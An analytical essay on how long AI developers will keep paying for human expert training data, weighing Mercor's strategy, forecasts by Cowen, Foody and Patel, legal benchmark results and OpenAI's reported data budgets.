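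Mercor wants to depend less on model builders. It expects AI startups and large companies in other industries to bring in more than half of its revenue by 2028, and model builders less than a third by 2030. It plans to write tests based on how a particular company works, then help that company train an open model to do better on them. How a company works is the kind of local knowledge Hayek described, and it keeps changing, so demand for it could outlast demand from model builders. But much of it would have to come from the customer's own employees rather than Mercor's network of experts.

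Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He made the claim while announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million, so it was also a sales pitch. In March he had written that for decades there would still be tasks that people can do and models cannot. He may well be right, but a developer will pay for such tasks only if they matter to enough of its users.

Investors have more reason than vendors to be careful, although they too can be too optimistic. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a Chinese vendor valued at 33 times its $30 million in orders. Mercor's valuation has grown more slowly than its sales. In October 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion, about 13 times its annualised revenue at the end of that year. In November 2026 they valued it at $20 billion, less than seven times its annualised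 revenue. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue when growth slows, and they would also pay less if they doubted that customers would keep buying.

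## How long do forecasters expect the window to last?

Investors' valuations reflect a guess about how long developers will keep buying expert work, but they don't include a date. Other people have given dates or lengths of time, ranging from six months to several decades. The forecasts vary so much partly because they predict different events, such as a legal scholar being unable to find a mistake, a contractor being unable to find work, or an AI system outperforming every expert.

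### Could Cass Sunstein still stump a model?

The most precise forecasts date from 16 October 2025, when Tyler Cowen asked Brendan Foody on Conversations with Tyler how soon Sunstein would be unable to stump the best models in an on-the-spot test of knowledge. Foody expected models to take a long time to acquire legal taste, but thought that in "about two or three years" Sunstein might need a week to find a mistake. Cowen guessed six months. He said Sunstein could probably still find an error with 1,000 questions, but that in less than a year, fifty might not be enough.

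Cowen's fifty questions and Foody's week describe almost the same level of skill, so Cowen and Foody mostly disagreed about the date. If a question takes half an hour to draft, a person can draft 80 in a 40-hour week, and one mistake in 80 is a failure rate of about 1.25 percent. A model with a failure rate of about 1.4 percent has an even chance of answering fifty questions without a mistake.

Cowen gave no reason for his guess. Foody pointed to Sunstein's knowledge of niche areas of law, and noted that the answer depends on how strictly one defines an error. He had a commercial interest in the answer, since Mercor sells questions written by lawyers and had hired Sunstein to advise on its tests.

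The six months in Cowen's forecast ran out in April 2026, and the year ran out in October. Neither man proposed a formal test, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a study with 16 professors of contract law. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask in office hours, and the team chose 40 of them. The professors and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, wrote answers. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors picked the answer they would rather give a student.

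They preferred the AI answers about 75 percent of the time. The best professor won 51 percent of comparisons with the two systems, and the worst won 3 percent. The AI systems' lead hardly varied between questions about what a case held and questions about legal policy, which have no single right answer. That is some evidence against Foody's view that taste will hold models back in law, though a short answer for a student offers little opportunity to show Sunstein's kind of taste.

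The professors flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.1 percent of their colleagues' answers. At a rate of 3.5 percent, a set of fifty answers would contain at least one flagged answer about five times in six. Sunstein would also choose harder questions than a first-year student. But Salinas and colleagues found no sign that the strongest professors saw flaws that others missed. Professors whose own answers did well were about as likely as the rest to prefer the AI answer.

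The professors made these judgements in August 2025, two months before the interview, so they show how good models were when Cowen made his guess. The team used another AI model to rank newer models, and it put Claude Opus 4.7 first. That ranking shows which answers the AI judge preferred, but not how often a scholar could find a mistake in them.

More recent evidence comes from Mercor's own tests, including one that Sunstein advises and that is the closest to his expertise. Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* (2026) reports that the best score on this test was 78.7 percent in September 2026. In a sample task, a model drafts a contract for a company that will crate a university's prototype and ship it to Dubai. Models tend to leave out both a clause that makes payment depend on the legislature funding it and a deadline for giving written notice of a claim.

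Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score on that test, about two points above the 76.6 percent scored by GPT-5, which was released in the summer of 2025. With only 100 tasks, a gap that small could easily be chance. So the best models seem to have improved little on this test in about a year, although some of the points they still miss may depend on criteria that other lawyers would dispute.

Scores on legal work depend heavily on the format. The table combines that result with others from Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* and its *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards from late 2026.

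| Test | What the model has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX, Big Law Associate | Draft or analyse in response to one request, with partial credit | 78.7% |
| APEX-Agents, Corporate Lawyer | Work through files and meet every criterion at the first attempt | 73.4% |
| RedlineBench | Negotiate a contract over four alternating turns | 49.5% |
| Harvey LAB | Produce finished memos and marked-up contracts in 24 practice areas | 27.4% |

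*LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal tasks in Chinese, similarly found that most strong models did better on exam-style questions than on consultations, where they had to organise a client's facts and work out what the client wanted.

If Sunstein is allowed to attach a contract to his question, Cowen's forecast was almost certainly too early. It could still have been right for short questions without documents, because models do best on those. The two or three years Foody forecast would end between October 2027 and October 2028.

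### From two years to several decades

Foody made another forecast in the same interview. Its deadline has passed, and by his own company's measure he was right. He said he would be shocked if models did not become "enormously capable" at very long tasks with many tools within six to twelve months. On *APEX-Agents* (2026), Mercor's test of such work, the top score rose from 24 percent in January to 84.2 percent on the company's leaderboard in late 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Mercor (2026) revised the test in September and stopped rewarding noncommittal answers. But the top score kept rising after the change, from the 68.6 percent that Claude Fable 5.1 scored in September.

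That success weakens the case for a long window in this kind of work. Nine months after Mercor published the test, experts writing similar tasks would have found far fewer that the best model failed.

One of Mercor's contractors expected the work of training AI to last another two years, or five with luck, which is a shorter estimate than the vendors give. The contractor spoke to Parmy Olson for a February 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, republished by Advisor Perspectives as *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* Olson thought automation would probably catch up with expert trainers eventually, as it had with many of the lower-paid people who labelled data before them.

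The contractor's two-year and five-year estimates run to February 2028 and February 2031. A contractor sees only a few projects, but one who is deciding whether to keep another career going has good reason to be realistic.

Ten months later, experts could still find plenty of failures. Mercor has had its specialists write new tasks for existing public tests, and reports separate scores for the old and new tasks. On GDPval, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3 percent on the original tasks and 75.8 percent on the new ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of long tasks on a computer's command line, it scored 83.5 percent on the original tasks and 47.5 percent on the new ones. Mercor may have kept the tasks that models found hardest, and the original tasks may have leaked into training, either of which would widen the gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, Claude Opus 5 scored higher on Mercor's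 questions (61.0 percent) than on the originals (52.0 percent), so even a vendor with thousands of specialists did not produce harder academic questions there.

Foody expects a much longer window. He told Olson that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is at least a decade away, and he has rejected the idea that the work will end in three years. He also says AI researchers expect data work to dominate in five to ten years, though this forecast is second-hand and can't be checked for years.

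Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, argues partly from history. He says that earlier technologies destroyed jobs but created whole new categories of work, and that most of the job categories in official US statistics did not exist before the industrial revolution. If the economy keeps producing new tasks, people will have new things to teach. But his own examples include home producers who lost their work to machines and clerks who lost theirs to spreadsheets, even though new jobs appeared elsewhere. A new task also needs a human teacher only if models can't learn it from older tasks or by trying it.

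Foody also told Olson that Mercor would increase its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Mercor had about 30,000 contractors at the time, and an increase of three orders of magnitude would take it to 30 million, equal to about one in six American workers. The phrase is therefore better evidence of ambition than of expected demand.

Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs the data vendor Invisible Technologies, expects demand for human data to last for decades (20VC interview, *Who Wins the Data Labelling Race & Why AI Needs Forward-Deployed Engineers*, 31 December 2025). Under Fitzpatrick, Invisible had raised $100 million and reached $200 million in annual recurring revenue, so he too has a lot to gain if buyers and investors agree with him. Nothing in the next few years could prove the forecast right, and it could hold even if the window for each kind of work is short.

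### What the budgets imply

A company that plans to spend heavily on experts in 2030 presumably expects them to still be useful then. OpenAI's reported budgets therefore imply forecasts of how long experts will remain useful, but two of those forecasts conflict.

According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data "this year" and only $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. PC Gamer suggested that OpenAI might be moving towards training on AI-generated data. The forecast would be strong evidence for a short window if it were recent.

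*OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 9 October 2024) reported the same projections, including a $14 billion loss in 2026 and $100 billion of revenue in 2029. TheWrap's column *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position*, from the same month, lists the $500 million among OpenAI's costs for 2024. PC Gamer also assigns $4 billion of revenue to 2025 that TheWrap assigns to 2024, so PC Gamer's dates seem to be off by at least a year.

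In 2025 The Information reported a very different projection, in which OpenAI's spending on experts and training environments would rise from $1 billion that year to $8 billion in 2030.

| | 2024 projection | 2025 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | $500 million (2024) | $1 billion (2025) |
| Later amount | $200 million a year (late in the decade) | $8 billion (2030) |
| Average change per year | About −17%, if spending reaches $200 million in 2029 | About +52% |
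| Category | Data | Experts and training environments |

The two projections may cover different categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* discusses the falling data costs alongside OpenAI's licensing deals with media companies. If much of the $500 million was for licences, OpenAI could have expected to pay publishers less without expecting to pay lawyers less, and both projections could be right.

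If the first figure did include most expert work, the amount OpenAI expected to spend around 2030 rose 40-fold within about a year. A plausible reason is that OpenAI made the 2024 projection at about the time it released o1, which Epoch AI says started the current wave of reinforcement learning. The first reinforcement learning tasks were in mathematics and coding, so in October 2024 OpenAI could hardly have budgeted for simulated offices, which nobody was planning to buy yet.

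The 2025 projection is therefore the better guide to what OpenAI expected from experts. Assuming steady growth, it totals about $22 billion over six years. Foody's account of developers' budgets in March 2026 is consistent with the projection.

OpenAI could spend far more on data while experts became less important to the company, as measured by data's share of revenue. In 2024, OpenAI spent $500 million on data and expected revenue of $4 billion, a share of about 12 percent. If revenue reached the $100 billion that it then expected for 2029, spending $8 billion on data would take 8 percent.

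Companies can also easily abandon a projection. OpenAI made these projections for investors, and data vendors' projects are short. A shorter commitment is in some ways more informative. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. This implies only that Anthropic expected the environments to remain useful for about as long as it would take to build and use them.

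### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that these purchases are hard to reconcile with a belief that human-level AI is near.

1. AI developers pay to build particular skills into models, such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel.
2. A learner like a person would not need this training, because people pick up unfamiliar software on the job.
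3. Models will either soon learn on the job in this way, or they won't.
4. If they will, building in the skills beforehand is pointless.
5. If they won't, human-level AI is not near.

Patel argues that people who expect human-level AI soon should not be enthusiastic about this kind of training. By human-level AI, he means something like a system that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks the developers' spending suggests that they expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

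Patel's best example comes from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel objects that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job is full of such small tasks. A new colleague could learn this one from a few corrections. If a custom training project cost $20,000 and saved the biologist half an hour a week, at $100 an hour it would save $2,600 a year and take nearly eight years to pay for itself.

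The dilemma implies that much of expert trainers' work will last until models can learn on the job. Patel expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought models might take another five to ten years to learn as well as a person does. That would put the end of the window between about 2030 and 2035. He expected human-level AI in "the next decade or two".

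Premise 4 is the easiest to attack, because training can pay for itself before something better replaces it. If a batch of expert work costs $10 million and brings in an extra $1 million a month, it earns back its cost in ten months. A developer that expects models to learn on the job in two years should still buy it. The purchase shows only that the developer doesn't expect such models within those ten months. Developers replace their models every few months, so they can buy a lot of expert work on this basis while expecting human-level AI quite soon.

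Patel answers another objection to the same premise, that teaching a skill once in training may be cheaper than having every user's copy of the model learn it separately. He agrees about common tools such as browsers but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. He has a stronger answer because he expects copies of an advanced AI to merge what they learn, so one copy could learn a skill at work and pass it to the rest. Teaching the skill in training would then save very little, unless customers refused to let the developer share what its model had learned while working for them.

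Premise 3 also leaves out the most likely path, in which models get a little better at learning on the job each year. Patel himself expects gradual progress. If a future model needed ten worked examples of a task where an earlier one needed a thousand, a developer could buy a hundredth as many examples from tax lawyers, or spend the same money on examples from a hundred times as many kinds of work. Expert input would become less valuable within each field before it became unnecessary overall.

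The most ambitious reply is that models don't have to learn like people yet. Expert-made training only has to produce an AI system that is very good at AI research, and many copies of that system could then work out how to build a better learner. On this view, developers would be right to spend billions on experts for a few years and then stop.

Patel finds this very implausible. People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could solve it. He also points out that a model doesn't need to know how to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides to automate AI research, so developers who really believed in this approach would not pay for training in those skills.

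His point about PowerPoint is weaker than it looks. A developer can sell a model that makes good slides and use the revenue to pay for AI research. I would expect a company that believes in the bridge but has to earn money in the meantime to buy both kinds of training.

Patel's other objection is somewhat weaker now than when he made it. Models have helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a system can discover something new without learning as a child does. But a proof checker can verify a model's proof immediately, whereas it might take months of ordinary work to see whether a new way of learning on the job is better. The evidence still supports Patel on that kind of work, as the models' failures on Epoch AI's own office tasks suggest.

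### When AI outperforms the top experts

OpenAI has set a date for something close to the end of the window. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, the company said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, not a forecast, and OpenAI has obvious commercial reasons to announce ambitious targets. The date falls one month after the contractor's two years end and in the middle of Foody's range for the week-long search.

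The dates are nearly the same, but they are for different events. An automated AI researcher could run experiments on models without knowing how a court clerk handles a late filing. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, uses a broader milestone called top-expert-dominating AI, which would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A tax lawyer would have much less to teach such a system about tax law, and it would usually answer correctly when she invented a question to trip it up.

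She could still correct the AI occasionally. Suppose the AI gets 1 percent of questions wrong, she gets 5 percent wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. When exactly one of them is wrong, she is right about 16 percent of the time, so reviewing six of these disagreements would turn up roughly one mistake by the AI. That might be worth paying for in a large estate but not in a routine tax return. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.1 percent, she would be right in fewer than one disagreement in fifty.

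Better reasoning can't supply a fact that nobody has recorded. Suppose a client in a lawsuit has told no one the lowest settlement she would accept. An AI system that was a better lawyer than anyone alive might estimate the figure from her emails, but it would still have to ask her to be sure.

But the AI company wouldn't need a data vendor to find out. The client wants a good settlement, so she will tell the system herself, probably without being paid. People will still supply private facts after models have surpassed the experts, but most will do so as customers.

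Some knowledge is neither confidential nor written down. For example, many lawyers may know that a particular court rejects filings in a certain format. A developer could buy that knowledge from one of them today, but an agent that submitted thousands of filings and remembered which ones were rejected could learn it without a lawyer's help. Patel's on-the-job learner would therefore close the window for experts to teach this kind of knowledge.

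Preferences raise a different problem, because people partly decide what they prefer. Anna would keep her tax break on either sale date. A model can calculate what each date would cost her, but she has to decide whether getting the money sooner is worth the difference. A good enough model might predict her choice, but she could still change her mind, and there would be no grounds for calling that a mistake.

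A developer faces similar choices about millions of users, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who has made a bad investment. A model can predict what people want, but the developer needs fresh answers from people to check whether the prediction is still right. About 1,070 randomly chosen people, most of whom would not need to be experts in anything, are enough to measure how common a preference is to within three percentage points. Surveying them at $20 each would cost only about $21,000.
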